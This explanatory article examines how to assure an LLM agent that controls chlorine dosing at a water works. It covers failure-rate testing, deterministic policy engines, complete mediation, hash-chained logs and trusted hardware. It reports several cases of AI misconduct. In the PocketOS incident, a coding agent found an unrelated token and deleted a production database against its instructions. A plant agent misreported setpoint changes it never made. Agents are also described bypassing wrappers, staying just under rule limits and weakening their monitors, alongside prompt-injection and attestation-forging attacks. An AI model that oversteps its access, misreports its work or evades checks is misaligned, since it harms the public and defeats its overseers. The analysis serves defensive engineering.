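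To draw a representative sample, testers also need to know which situations the system will face and how often. Rabanser and colleagues argue that LLM agents have no fixed distribution of situations, because they may encounter any web page, tool or instruction. This objection is weaker for the dosing agent, because it controls only two quantities and a real works would have years of records on its river. There is no comparable record for the maintenance notes and other free text that the agent reads, so the operator could make its case more easily if the agent did not read them.

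The agent's requests may not be independent trials. Its 200 requests on a given day share the same river, sensors and much of the same text, so if it misreads the situation in the morning, it may go on misreading it until the evening. In the extreme case, a whole day counts as one trial. Then 3,000 clean requests are only 15 clean days, and the upper limit on the chance of a bad day is 18%.

Pan and colleagues analysed reports from California on how often self-driving test cars left autonomous mode. Pony AI's monthly counts varied about three times as much as independent events would, and Waymo's about twice as much. Waymo's rate seemed to be falling by about 2% a month, but once the researchers allowed for the extra variation, they could not distinguish the trend from no change.

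A measured success rate is strong evidence only if the system stays the same after testing. The operator might revise the agent's instructions, and the vendor might later replace the model behind it. Strictly speaking, the count of failure-free trials returns to zero after each change, because the earlier trials tested a different system. Some of the old evidence surely still applies, but nobody has a good way to tell how much. Pan and colleagues propose that the operator document every change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects.

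Even a change that fixes a known fault can make the software worse. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and that running the software for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to become confident in a fix. Researchers have paid little attention to this problem in agents. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, classified 262 papers on validating agents and found 105 mainly about behaviour but only 14 about whether a result stays valid over time. They did not judge the papers' quality, so the 14 might still contain good methods.

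**A measured failure rate doesn't account for attackers.** It describes what happens when situations arise by chance, but an attacker chooses them. If a filter misses 1 harmful request in 1,000, it will probably catch one picked at random, but an attacker can look for the kind it misses and use it repeatedly. Attackers can evade filters this way, as the NIST filings described earlier warn, and a thousand trials without a failure on ordinary requests put no limit on how often they succeed. If the operator hires people to attack the filter and they fail, that is some evidence that the attack is difficult, but it doesn't establish a failure rate, because the next attacker may be better.

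### What measurements of agents have found

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton made one of the more careful attempts to measure reliability separately from ability. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two sets of tasks. One set has 165 general assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. The other has 26 simulated airline customer service tasks, including refunds and booking changes. Each agent did each task five times under the same conditions.

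The consistency score for a task is (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails all five, because both get the same result every time. Four successes out of five score only 0.36, and three score 0.04.

Consistency was low for all the models. The researchers had set the models' deliberate randomness to zero where they could, so most of the remaining variation probably came from details of how the computers do arithmetic. A utility therefore can't make an agent fully repeatable just by turning off the randomness. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

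Over 24 months of new models, accuracy rose a lot but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability rose moderately in customer service and barely at all on the general tasks. Recent models did judge their own chances of success more accurately on average, and they broke the rules of the customer service task much less often. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues left rule violations out of their overall score because an average can hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the other 1%.

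These results come from ordinary office tasks, with one software setup for each task set, and the study did not include deliberate attacks. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and later ones may do better. But even a perfect score on task sets of this size could not show that an agent is reliable enough for infrastructure. By the calculation above, a perfect score supports a failure rate below 1.8% for 165 tasks and below about 11% for 26 tasks. Repeating each task five times shows whether the agent is consistent, but it does not test the agent in new situations.

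According to Wallsten and Lam, the Princeton researchers' comment to NIST gave a reliability range of 99.9% to 99.999% for critical infrastructure and called for agreed ways of evaluating reliability. A tester would need 3,000 independent trials without a failure to demonstrate 99.9% reliability, and 300,000 to demonstrate 99.999%.

The grading would also have to be far more accurate than it is now. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of the original 50 customer service tasks because other researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answers in the key. An evaluation that misgrades even 1 task in 100 can't distinguish an agent that fails 1 time in 1,000 from one that fails 1 time in 200.

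Evidence from live plants is even more limited. In *Narrow and Deep*, two of 14 plant runs missed the target band. Even if those runs were a fair sample of the plant's conditions, that result would be consistent with a true failure rate as high as 38%.

### Could an agent earn an error rate, as people do?

Someone who works in industrial safety might object that this standard is unfair. Safety engineers estimate how often pumps, valves and sensors will fail, and how often a human operator will misread a gauge or skip a step. Those estimates are rough, and nobody requires 3,400 years of evidence before letting a person run the night shift. The people who dose the water now will choose the wrong dose in some storms, and an agent that did so in fewer storms would make customers safer.

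Much of this is right. Littlewood and Strigini start from the premise that software should have numerical targets where engineers treat other risks numerically. They defend even the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, because 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure. They also note that people are known to make many errors in surgery, so a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk.

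A comparison with people also needs much less testing. Suppose the works' records show that the staff let the residual fall below 0.2 mg/l in 1 storm out of 20. To show that the agent does better, the operator needs about 60 storms without a failure, because 3/60 is 1 in 20. This would take five years with real storms or a day or two with simulated ones. It would be odd for a regulator to accept an estimated failure rate for the staff but refuse to consider one for the agent.

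Regulators have good reasons not to treat an estimate for an agent like one for human operators. People differ, so a colleague would often catch or avoid a mistake that one operator makes in a storm. If 500 works install the same agent, they all share its weaknesses, and one unusual storm or successful attack could affect many towns at once. An estimate for human operators also draws on many people doing similar work for years, and their habits change slowly. A vendor can replace an agent's model overnight, so an estimate for the agent may describe a version that no longer exists.

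Driverless cars show what kind of record would help. The California data that Pan and colleagues used cover two years and include 479 occasions when a car left autonomous mode, along with the miles each company drove. The miles are needed to turn the count into a rate. Waymo had the most events, 224, but the lowest rate, 0.083 per 1,000 miles, while Zoox had only 58 events but a rate about seven times as high, 0.593. The rate fell clearly over time for two of the companies. Even these data are an imperfect guide to safety, because leaving autonomous mode is not a crash, and the count misses dangerous behavior when nobody takes over.

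According to Pan and colleagues, nobody has published comparable field data for LLM agents. Existing incident collections don't record how much the agents were used, so no one can calculate an incident rate from them. To build a usable record, the works would have to define a failure in advance, such as any residual outside 0.2 to 4.0 mg/l, and log every storm, including the uneventful ones. Each entry would need to include the model's version, instructions and tools.

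The works could start collecting this before it gives the agent any control. Staff would run the dosing as usual while the agent recorded what it would have done, and engineers would compare the two after each storm. This tests the agent in real conditions without putting customers at risk. But it can't show whether the agent would fail when dealing with the results of its own earlier mistakes, because its choices never reach the water.

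Works could also pool their records. If 100 of them ran the same agent and each had 12 storms a year, they would collect 3,000 storms in two and a half years, and with no failures they could claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 storms. A large storm hits several works at once, so the real number of independent trials would be lower. And if the vendor replaced the model every six months, each version would face at most 600 storms, which supports a claim of only 1 in 200. For a single works, that could still mean a failure about every 17 years. This may well be better than the staff can manage, but an operator who wants to promise no more than one failure in a thousand years has to find most of that reliability somewhere other than the agent's record.

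## What do a policy engine and an API wrapper prove?

Since an agent's own record cannot support very strong claims, vendors point to the software between the agent and the plant. At the works, the policy engine and the API wrapper contain no AI model, and an engineer can read both line by line. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of commands one program uses to operate another.) If they work correctly, they can guarantee that every request reaching the controller obeys the rules, however badly the agent behaves. This guarantee does not prove the operator's claim, because that claim is about the water rather than the requests.

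### One request, step by step

Suppose rain has started and the agent tries to raise the chlorine dose from 1.50 to 1.57 mg/l.

1. The agent produces a tool call, a structured message that names a command and its values: set_dose, 1.57.
2. The model-based filter passes the call and the wrapper intercepts it. Only the wrapper has a login for the dosing controller.
3. The wrapper attaches attributes, which are facts that the rules can refer to, such as who sent the call, the present dose and the readings of two chlorine sensors.
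4. The policy engine compares the call and its attributes with the rules and returns allow or deny.
5. If the answer is allow, the wrapper sends 1.57 to the controller. If the answer is deny, it sends the controller nothing and returns an error to the agent, which can try a different request.

The rules might look like this:

```
FORBID set_dose  if the two chlorine sensors differ by more than 0.3 mg/l
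ALLOW  set_dose  if the sender is the dosing agent
                 and the new dose is at most 3.0 mg/l
                 and the new dose is within 5% of the present dose
DENY   everything else
```

The engine allows 1.57 because it is less than 5% above 1.50. It would deny a request for 10 mg/l. It would also deny a command to silence an alarm, because no rule allows that. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that restricts which tools an agent may use. The system follows the same order, applying the rules that forbid before the rules that allow, and blocks any call that matches neither.

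### Why the answer does not vary

The policy engine is deterministic, so it returns the same answer given the same request, attributes and rules. A model-based filter may pass a request and block an identical one minutes later.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that if a check can give two different answers to the same request, nobody can verify its log afterwards. If the check is deterministic, a state inspector can rerun last month's 6,000 requests through the same version of the rules and see whether every decision comes out the same.

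If the engine refuses 3.01 mg/l once, it will refuse it under the same conditions every time, so there is no failure probability to estimate from repeated trials. But it will apply a mistake in its rules just as consistently. If somebody typed 30 instead of 3.0 and left out the 5% rule, the engine would allow 10 mg/l every time.

### What a proof about a policy language covers

Developers cannot test every possible request, so some use formal verification, a mathematical proof that software or a model of it has a stated property. A computer checks each step of the proof.

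The main example is Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services. According to *Cedar* (2024), its designers modelled the language in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof assistant, and proved properties of the design. One property worth proving is that a single matching "forbid" rule overrides any number of "allow" rules. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) reports that the team found and fixed four bugs while building the model and its proofs.

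Customers run a separate engine written in Rust, because Lean is a new language with few developers and lacks many useful libraries. The proofs therefore apply directly to the Lean model and only indirectly to the Rust program. The team also used differential testing, which runs both versions on the same inputs and compares their answers. This is good evidence that the two agree, but it covers only a sample of possible inputs.

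Engineers can also analyse a particular set of rules. *Cedar* gives the example of proving that a rewritten set of policies grants the same permissions as the original. Shi and colleagues use an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. At the works, an engineer could use a solver to check whether the rules allow any request above 3.0 mg/l. If the solver proves that they do not, the result covers every possible value, which no number of trials could do.

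Shi and colleagues use their solver to control changes to the rules. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A change from P to P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that the new policy allows nothing that the old one refused. In their system an LLM can propose new rules while the agent works. The software applies a narrowing automatically, but any other change needs approval. An attacker who tricks the LLM therefore cannot silently gain permissions for the agent.

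Shi and colleagues call narrowing safe because it only removes permissions. That is reasonable for an agent that handles email, but it can be wrong for a plant, where refusing an action can cause harm. Lowering the cap from 3.0 to 1.5 mg/l is a narrowing, but after a storm in which the river water uses up 1.4 mg/l, it would limit the residual to 0.1 mg/l.

Even a perfectly verified engine with correctly analysed rules leaves four things unproved:

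- that the rules cover the hazards
- that the attributes are true
- that no other route leads to the controller
- that a series of permitted actions is safe

### Rules that miss a hazard

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes that a requirement suits this kind of check when the software can observe the relevant facts before the action, the rule is clear-cut, and a mistake would be hard to correct later. In Koch's example of an agent that buys supplies for a company, "Purchases above €5,000 need human approval" is a suitable rule, but "rank suppliers fairly" is not, because it calls for judgment.

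At the works, "no dose above 3.0 mg/l" is a good rule for a policy engine. "Raise the dose early enough in a storm" is much harder to enforce, partly because the engine runs only when a request arrives.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a different kind of rule that can help with this. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response, and the trigger can be an action by the agent or a change in the surroundings, such as the start of rain in a driving system. The works could use such a rule to trigger the fallback described earlier, in which a fixed formula takes over the dosing when the residual gets too low. The rule would then be dosing the water rather than checking permissions, so engineers would have to show that the formula copes with storms. They could do this with ordinary control engineering, without studying the agent.

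A rule in Wang and colleagues' language can stop the agent or carry out a fixed action, but it can also prompt an LLM to reconsider, which is not a deterministic response. A regulator who sees "policy enforcement" in a vendor's brochure should therefore ask what happens after a rule is triggered.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Shi and colleagues' design because its guarantees depend heavily on people writing correct and complete policies by hand, which is error-prone. The same objection applies to Cedar and to the invented rules above.

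### Attributes that are false

The engine applies its rules to the present dose and the sensor readings without checking that either is accurate. Suppose the works adds a rule against cutting the dose when the residual is below 0.5 mg/l. If both sensors are fouled and show 0.8 mg/l when the water has 0.1, the engine will allow a cut, and its log will show a correct decision.

The source of the attributes also matters. If the agent fills in the "present dose" field, it can get a large increase past the 5% rule by misreporting that number. The wrapper should read the value directly from the controller.

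*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a more elaborate way of tying a decision to the facts behind it. The setting is cloud computing, where an agent might restart a service or change a firewall. The agent has no credentials and can only make proposals. Software turns each proposal into a structured contract that specifies the target, the conditions that must hold and how to reverse the change. The software also collects evidence, such as measurements and incident tickets, and computes a digest, a short code that changes if anyone alters the evidence.

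Each contract then gets a score for its possible consequences, a weighted sum of five factors: how much the change affects, what extra privileges it needs, how sensitive the data are, how hard it is to reverse, and how uncertain the evidence is. Contracts with higher scores must pass stricter checks, up to human signatures. If a contract passes, the system issues a signed certificate for that one change. A separate program, the broker, checks the certificate immediately before acting and confirms that conditions have not drifted since the approval.

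The drift check would be useful at the works. If an operator takes half an hour to approve a dose, the river may have changed by then. But the digest can only show that nobody altered the evidence after collection. He and Yu acknowledge that a compromised but authorised source could still sign false evidence. An uncompromised sensor with a dirty probe would cause the same problem.

### Six permitted increases of 5%

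The rules at the works allow the agent to change the dose by up to 5% at a time. Six increases of 5% multiply it by

1.05⁶ ≈ 1.34

so the dose rises by 34%, from 1.50 to 2.01 mg/l. At one request about every seven minutes, this takes roughly 40 minutes, and every request obeys the rules. After 14 increases the dose is 2.97. The cap stops the next one.

Small cuts are more dangerous here because the rules set no minimum dose. Eight cuts of 5% take the dose from 1.50 to just under 1.00 mg/l in about an hour. On a calm day the river water uses up 0.80 mg/l, which leaves a residual of about 0.195 mg/l, below the legal minimum of 0.2 mg/l.

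Kaptein and colleagues argue that this problem is typical of agents. Their standard example is an agent that reads a confidential database and then sends an email outside the company. It may have permission for both actions, but together they can leak the data. They propose that a rule should be able to use four inputs, which they write as

π(A, P, s\*, Σ)

Here A is the agent, P is the path of actions it has taken so far, s\* is the action it proposes, and Σ is a shared record that also covers other agents. The result is the probability that the action would break the rule. Ordinary access control typically uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. The software can keep a few running values, such as the total change since midnight, instead of rereading the whole path each time.

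The works could add such a rule by denying any request that would take the dose more than 20% above or below its value at midnight. If that value was 1.50 mg/l, the agent could set the dose anywhere between 1.20 and 1.80. The engine would then deny the fourth increase of 5%, which would bring the dose to 1.82. It would also deny cuts below 1.20, a dose that leaves a residual of 0.40 on a calm day. The safety layer in the live plant runs described earlier enforced a limit of this kind.

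The new rule repairs the case of many changes on one day, but problems remain:

- **Several days.** The agent can cut the dose by 20% on Monday and by another 20% on Tuesday. The dose is then 0.96 mg/l, and the residual is 0.16.
- **A severe storm.** If the river water starts using up 1.7 mg/l, the works needs a dose of at least 1.9. The rule stops the agent at 1.8, so the rule itself now keeps the water below the limit.
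- **Lost memory.** The wrapper has to remember the dose at midnight. If it restarts at noon and takes the noon value instead, the agent gets a fresh allowance.
- **Two quantities.** The agent also sets the speed of the outgoing pumps. Chlorine needs time to kill microbes, so a lower dose combined with faster pumping can be worse than either alone, and separate limits on each do not catch it.

The engineers could write more rules for these cases, but each one needs its own analysis and can create its own version of the storm problem. If the engine combines scores, adding rules can also produce refusals that nobody intended. Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores as if they were independent probabilities, so ten rules that each give a score of 0.1 combine to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. They also assume that agents do not plan around the rules, an assumption they call fragile. An agent that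 could see its own scores might learn to stay just under every limit while still reaching a forbidden result.

### Can the agent get around the wrapper?

Computer security has an old standard for a check like this, called a reference monitor. Every access must go through the monitor, it must be protected from unauthorised tampering, and it must be small enough to verify.

Engineers call the first requirement complete mediation. At the works, it means no command from the agent can reach the dosing controller without going through the wrapper. This depends mostly on the network and the controller, and very little on the wrapper's code. The controller may also accept commands from the operators' screen, an engineer's laptop or the vendor's remote support connection. If the agent's computer can reach any of these, or can send commands to the controller directly, the agent may be able to bypass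 the rules.

An agent that can write and run programs is especially hard to confine. Kaptein and colleagues point out that it can bypass the policy engine by calling a tool directly or starting another process. They say that complete interception is an assumption about the architecture and has not been proven. The proof by He and Yu that an agent cannot act without a certificate also depends on this assumption, since it starts from the premise that the infrastructure accepts changes only from the broker.

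The works can do a lot to make the assumption true. It can give the agent only the tools it needs and no ability to run code, put it on a separate network, and set the controller to accept dose commands only from the wrapper. An inspector can then sit at the agent's computer and try to reach the controller some other way. If every attempt fails, that is good evidence that the routes the inspector tried are blocked. A review of the network settings and every stored login covers more routes.

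The wrapper, the engine and the rules should run on a machine that the agent cannot tamper with. Checks inside the agent's own software are not enough if the agent can write code, because that code could skip them. The design also has to specify what happens when the engine crashes. Kaptein and colleagues recommend blocking all actions in that case wherever regulators require a guarantee. At the works, this would freeze the dose until something else takes over, just as halting the agent during a storm would.

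The works is well placed to keep the check small because its agent controls only two quantities, and a few short rules may be enough. More ambitious designs are much harder to verify. The parts that He and Yu say must be trustworthy include the policy engine, certificate issuer, broker, ledger, revocation controller and signing keys. If an attacker compromises these, the guarantees fail. Any part that relies on an LLM's judgment is also well beyond what anyone can currently verify.

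### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking management software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane's account and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry both support the April date, although IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* puts the deletion in May.

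The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it found that its credentials did not match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete storage on Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent sent one command, and the deletion took nine seconds.

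Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane's that the agent found the token on a user's machine and that the token gave access to everything in the account. Crane writes that Railway did not offer tokens with narrower permissions. Abdelwahab writes that it did, but that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Crane at first had to restore a three-month-old backup, but Railway later recovered the data, according to Abdelwahab.

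This was a failure of scope, because a valid token permitted far more than its task required. A policy engine checking the token's permissions would have correctly allowed it to delete storage. Written instructions did not stop the agent either. Crane reports that it had been told not to run destructive commands unless asked, and it later listed the rules it had broken. That list is weak evidence of why it acted, because an LLM can generate a plausible explanation after the fact.

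The deletion is also an example of incomplete mediation. Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo a storage deletion, but its API, which the agent used, did not. Railway has since added the same delay to the API (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). Misconfigured test boundaries also let AI agents reach real systems in 2026.

The works should therefore search the agent's computer for every stored login and find out what each one allows. The wrapper's own login should be able to change only the dose and the pump speed, so that an agent that obtained it could not reprogram the controller.

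### How well have researchers tested these designs?

Researchers have published some impressive results for rule enforcement, but almost entirely on software tasks and simulations.

| Design | Test | Main results | Physical equipment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Benchmarks for coding, robot tasks and driving | Over 90% of unsafe code runs stopped; no hazardous robot tasks completed; full compliance in driving scenarios | No |
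| Shi and colleagues | Two benchmarks in which attackers plant instructions for the agent | Successful attacks down from 39.9% to 1.0%, and from 70.3% to 3.9% | No |
| Kaptein and colleagues | No experiment | None | No |
| He and Yu | 500 proposed changes to computer systems, each run five times on one workstation | 0.4% unsafe admissions; 96.8% agreement with experts on which checks to apply | No |

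Wang and colleagues wrote their first set of rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the benchmarks. One rule stops a robot from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of suitable objects. This shows that the software can enforce a rule for a hazard that somebody has already described. The share of safe robot tasks completed fell modestly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. The result does not show how many hazards an engineer would miss without such descriptions.

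In a second experiment, the same team asked OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, to write the rules. Its rules caught 87% of risky code and about 71% of hazardous robot tasks, and they prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. The enforcement software was the same in both experiments, so the difference in results came from the rules. An experienced plant engineer might write much better rules than o1 did.

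Shi and colleagues made their test fairly hard by assuming a careless user who approved every request for more permissions, and the attacks still rarely succeeded. But they excluded attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs. The planted maintenance note described earlier, with its instruction to raise the chlorine dose to the maximum, could be such an attack. The rules would allow the agent to raise the dose to 2.97 mg/l in 5% steps.

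He and Yu measured a 0.4% rate of unsafe admissions, which would mean 292 a year at 73,000 requests. They call their measurements preliminary, and nobody knows whether the rate would be similar at a water works. Their certificates guarantee that a change has passed the required checks, but the checks can be wrong, especially those that involve scoring or judging the proposal.

The live plant runs in *Narrow and Deep* remain the closest evidence from physical equipment. They support the claim that a layer of this kind can work in a real plant, but there were too few runs, in too few conditions, to show that the limits were right.

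### Necessary, but is it sufficient?

Many people in the industry now hold that an agent needs a deterministic layer outside its model. Several companies said so in their comments to NIST, and Crane drew the same conclusion from losing his database. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* argues that architecture enforces behavior that a prompt can only request.

The case for enforcing limits outside the agent is strong when the agent acts alone. An instruction only makes a bad action less likely, and an attacker may find a way around it. If a dose of 10 mg/l must never reach the controller, something other than the agent has to stop it. A policy engine can do this, but so can a person if the agent only advises, and a hardwired interlock can guard against some hazards whatever the software does.

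A service that gives an agent a fixed set of tools limits what the agent can do through that service. The agent can still use a permitted tool badly, or find a token for another route, as the agent at PocketOS did. Some vendors nevertheless suggest that such a layer is enough. Abdelwahab describes a Railway service of this kind and concludes that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". Koch, by contrast, argues that filtering actions usually cannot make an agent safe if it has broad access, and that designers should begin by narrowing the access.

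Simple rules can, however, support most of the works' claim. Suppose years of records show that the river water uses up between 0.8 and 2.0 mg/l of chlorine, whatever the weather. A dose of 2.2 mg/l then always leaves at least 0.2, and a dose of 3.0 never leaves more than 2.2. If the dose starts between 2.2 and 3.0 and the engine allows only values in that range, the residual stays within the safe limits whatever the agent requests, even if it requests nothing during an entire storm.

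This would make the works use more chlorine. On a calm day, the lowest permitted dose would leave 1.4 mg/l in the water, twice the 0.7 mg/l that customers get now, and some of them would probably notice the taste. The agent would also have much less to do, so the operator might reasonably ask whether it was worth installing.

The guarantee would still hold only if the river never uses up more than 2.0 mg/l, the pump delivers the dose it is set to, and no other route leads to the controller. An inspector can examine each of these assumptions without understanding the agent. River records, for example, are good evidence for the first, although an exceptional flood could exceed anything on record. The inspector also has to confirm that the rules running at the works are the ones the engineers analysed.

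## What do signed logs and trusted hardware prove?

The engineers' analysis of the rules is of little use if the works runs different rules, which could happen if someone edited the file or an update restored an old version. Tamper-evident logs and trusted hardware can provide very good evidence of which software the works loaded and what it recorded, but this evidence alone doesn't establish the operator's claim about the water.

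### A log that reveals tampering

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short code of fixed length, and changing a single character of the data gives a completely different code. In a hash-chained log, the software calculates each entry's code from the entry itself and the code before it:

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the entry, cᵢ is its code and H is the hash function.

Real hashes take too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy one. It multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the dose in hundredths of a mg/l and keeps the last three digits. The starting code is 0.

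| Entry | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00, dose set to 1.50 | 7 × 0 + 150 = 150 | 150 |
| 09:07, dose set to 1.57 | 7 × 150 + 157 = 1207 | 207 |
| 09:14, dose set to 1.64 | 7 × 207 + 164 = 1613 | 613 |

Suppose someone later changes the 09:07 entry to 1.50. An inspector who repeats the calculation gets 200 instead of 207, so the entry is not the one the software wrote. A more careful forger would also replace the 207 with 200, but then the last code comes out as 564 instead of 613. If the forger replaces that as well, the whole log is consistent again. The inspector can catch this only with a copy of the original final code, 613, kept somewhere the forger cannot reach. If the works sent its latest code to the regulator every midnight, only changes to entries made since the last midnight could go undetected.

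It is easy to change the input without changing the toy hash. Replacing 1.57 with 11.57 still gives 207, because the calculation keeps only the last three digits. SHA-256, a widely used hash, has about 10⁷⁷ possible codes, and nobody has published two inputs that produce the same one.

Deleting the 09:14 entry leaves a valid two-entry log that ends in 207, so the inspector also needs the outside copy to detect the deletion. If the software never wrote an entry, checking the chain won't reveal the omission.

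### Measuring the software

The chain protects entries only after the software has written them. Someone who replaces the software can make it write false entries from the start, and the codes will all be correct.

Suppose the works runs its wrapper, policy engine and logging program together in a trusted execution environment (TEE). Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that a TEE separates who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. The server's administrators can still switch it off, but they should not be able to read or change what runs inside the TEE.

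The TEE can also produce a remote attestation, a signed statement that it loaded a particular piece of code. At the works, this could happen as follows:

1. When the program starts, the hardware calculates a hash of the code it is loading. Engineers call this hash the measurement.
2. A separate computer, the verifier, sends a random number that it has never used before.
3. The hardware signs a statement containing the measurement, the random number and the latest code from the log. It uses a secret key that should never leave the chip.
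4. The verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, checks the random number and compares the measurement with the value it expects.
5. If everything matches, the dosing controller accepts commands from the program.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives standard names to the parties in remote attestation. It is an informational document, not a standard, from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet.

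| Role | What it does | At the works |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence about itself | The server with the TEE |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware | The chip maker |
| Reference Value Provider | Supplies the expected measurement | The engineers who analysed and built the software |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the expected values | A computer outside the vendor's control |
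| Relying Party | Acts on the verifier's result | The dosing controller, or a gateway in front of it |

One proposed use is in the control of critical infrastructure. Equipment in a power grid or a hazardous chemical process would accept commands only from software that has passed this kind of check.

The random number stops an attacker from replaying last month's statement. But even a fresh statement describes a single moment, and Birkholz and colleagues point out that the machine's state can change immediately afterwards, so the verifier has to keep checking. They also note that many TEEs have no trustworthy clock. In that case the "09:07" in the log comes from an ordinary clock that an administrator could reset, and the chain proves the order of the entries but not their times.

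The measurement covers only what the hardware hashed. If the policy engine reads its rules from a separate file after starting, somebody could change the cap from 3.0 to 30 without affecting the measurement. The engineers should build the rules into the measured package, or have the program hash the file and add the hash to the statement. The agent's LLM is harder to cover because it often runs in its vendor's data centre, where the server at the works cannot measure it.

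### A perfect record of a bad dose

Each part of this evidence supports a fairly narrow claim:

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The measurement matches the expected value | The hardware loaded the approved code | Whether the approved code is safe |
| The signature and random number are valid | Genuine hardware signed the statement recently | Whether an attacker has stolen the key |
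| The log's codes match a copy held elsewhere | Nobody has changed those entries since | Whether the entries were true and complete |
| The log shows "allow" beside a request | The policy engine permitted it | Whether the dose was right |

Suppose the engineers had approved the mistyped cap of 30 mg/l, with no 5% rule. They would calculate the expected measurement from the faulty rules, so it would match. At a works without the hardwired interlock, the agent could then request 10 mg/l. The engine would allow the request, the TEE would sign the record and the chain would be intact, so the log would be accurate even though the agent had poisoned people.

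Adding too little chlorine can leave even less evidence. If the agent sends no requests during a storm, a log of requests is blank, just as it would be if the logging program had crashed. The works should log the sensor readings every minute or so, because a gap would then show that something had stopped. The readings can still be wrong, and the TEE would sign them anyway.

### The agent's account and the controller's log

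The works could have four records of the same dose change. The agent reports that it raised the dose to 1.57 mg/l, the wrapper's log shows that it sent the command, the controller's log shows that the setpoint changed, and a downstream sensor measures the chlorine in the water. The controller's log is better evidence of the change than the agent's report because the controller made the change and the agent only requested it.

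An agent can also misreport its actions for the same reasons that it chooses bad ones. In *Narrow and Deep*, the plant's data showed that an agent had reported five setpoint changes it never made. An attacker who controls an agent can dictate its reports too. Signing those reports inside a trusted execution environment doesn't help much, since the signature proves only that the agent produced them.

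TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* gives the same advice in an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. It recommends keeping the receiving system's log where the agent cannot reach it, because agents have weakened their own monitors before. It also recommends treating the agent's account as a claim that still needs evidence.

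Two separately kept logs can also help show whether any command bypassed the wrapper. If the wrapper's log records 200 commands on Tuesday and the controller's log records 201 changes, one change came by another route. An operator may have made it at the screen, or the agent may have got around the wrapper. The inspector can tell which only if the controller's log identifies who sent each command. In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners ask operators to keep an AI system's identity distinct in logs for this kind of reason. If the agent shared a login with staff, the comparison would be almost useless. If all 73,000 commands in a year match, that is good evidence that nothing bypassed the wrapper that year.

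### Attacks on the hardware

All of this depends on the chip keeping its signing key secret, and in 2025 several research teams showed that it may not.

The Belgian university KU Leuven reports that its researchers, with colleagues in Birmingham, broke Intel and AMD protections using a circuit board that cost less than 50 euros. The attack, called Battering RAM, places the board between the processor and the memory. It requires limited physical access to the server and can be carried out without leaving a trace. A US team published a similar attack called WireTap. Intel acknowledges that an attacker could use either method to target the keys that sign attestations. Someone with such a key could produce a false statement, with a valid signature, that the approved code is running.

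Those two attacks worked only on an older type of memory, but TEE.fail, which researchers announced in October 2025, works on the newer type. Schneier describes it as a cheap, simple attack that takes three minutes, although the attacker also has to compromise the server's operating system. According to the news site SecurityWeek, it also breaks attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors, which many AI models run on.

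Intel and AMD did not treat these attacks as faults to fix. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD plans no mitigation for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Schneier objects that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves, another name for TEEs, are supposed to protect against.

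The makers' position is reasonable for a company that rents a server in a guarded data centre and mainly fears remote hackers. It is less reassuring for a regulator, who may need protection against the operator. The operator owns the server room and has the most reason to alter the records after bad water has reached customers. Intel advises anyone who relies on a platform to understand its physical protection. Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier might trust a device on its own premises but not one that somebody else owns, and the regulator does not own the server at the works. Sending the latest log code to the regulator every night is a cheap precaution, because it protects the older entries even if the chip fails.

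More attacks followed in 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that makes some writes to memory disappear, so the processor keeps using old data. The researchers used it to forge attestations on one of Intel's current systems. The device costs less than $200, and Intel and AMD again called the attack out of scope, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

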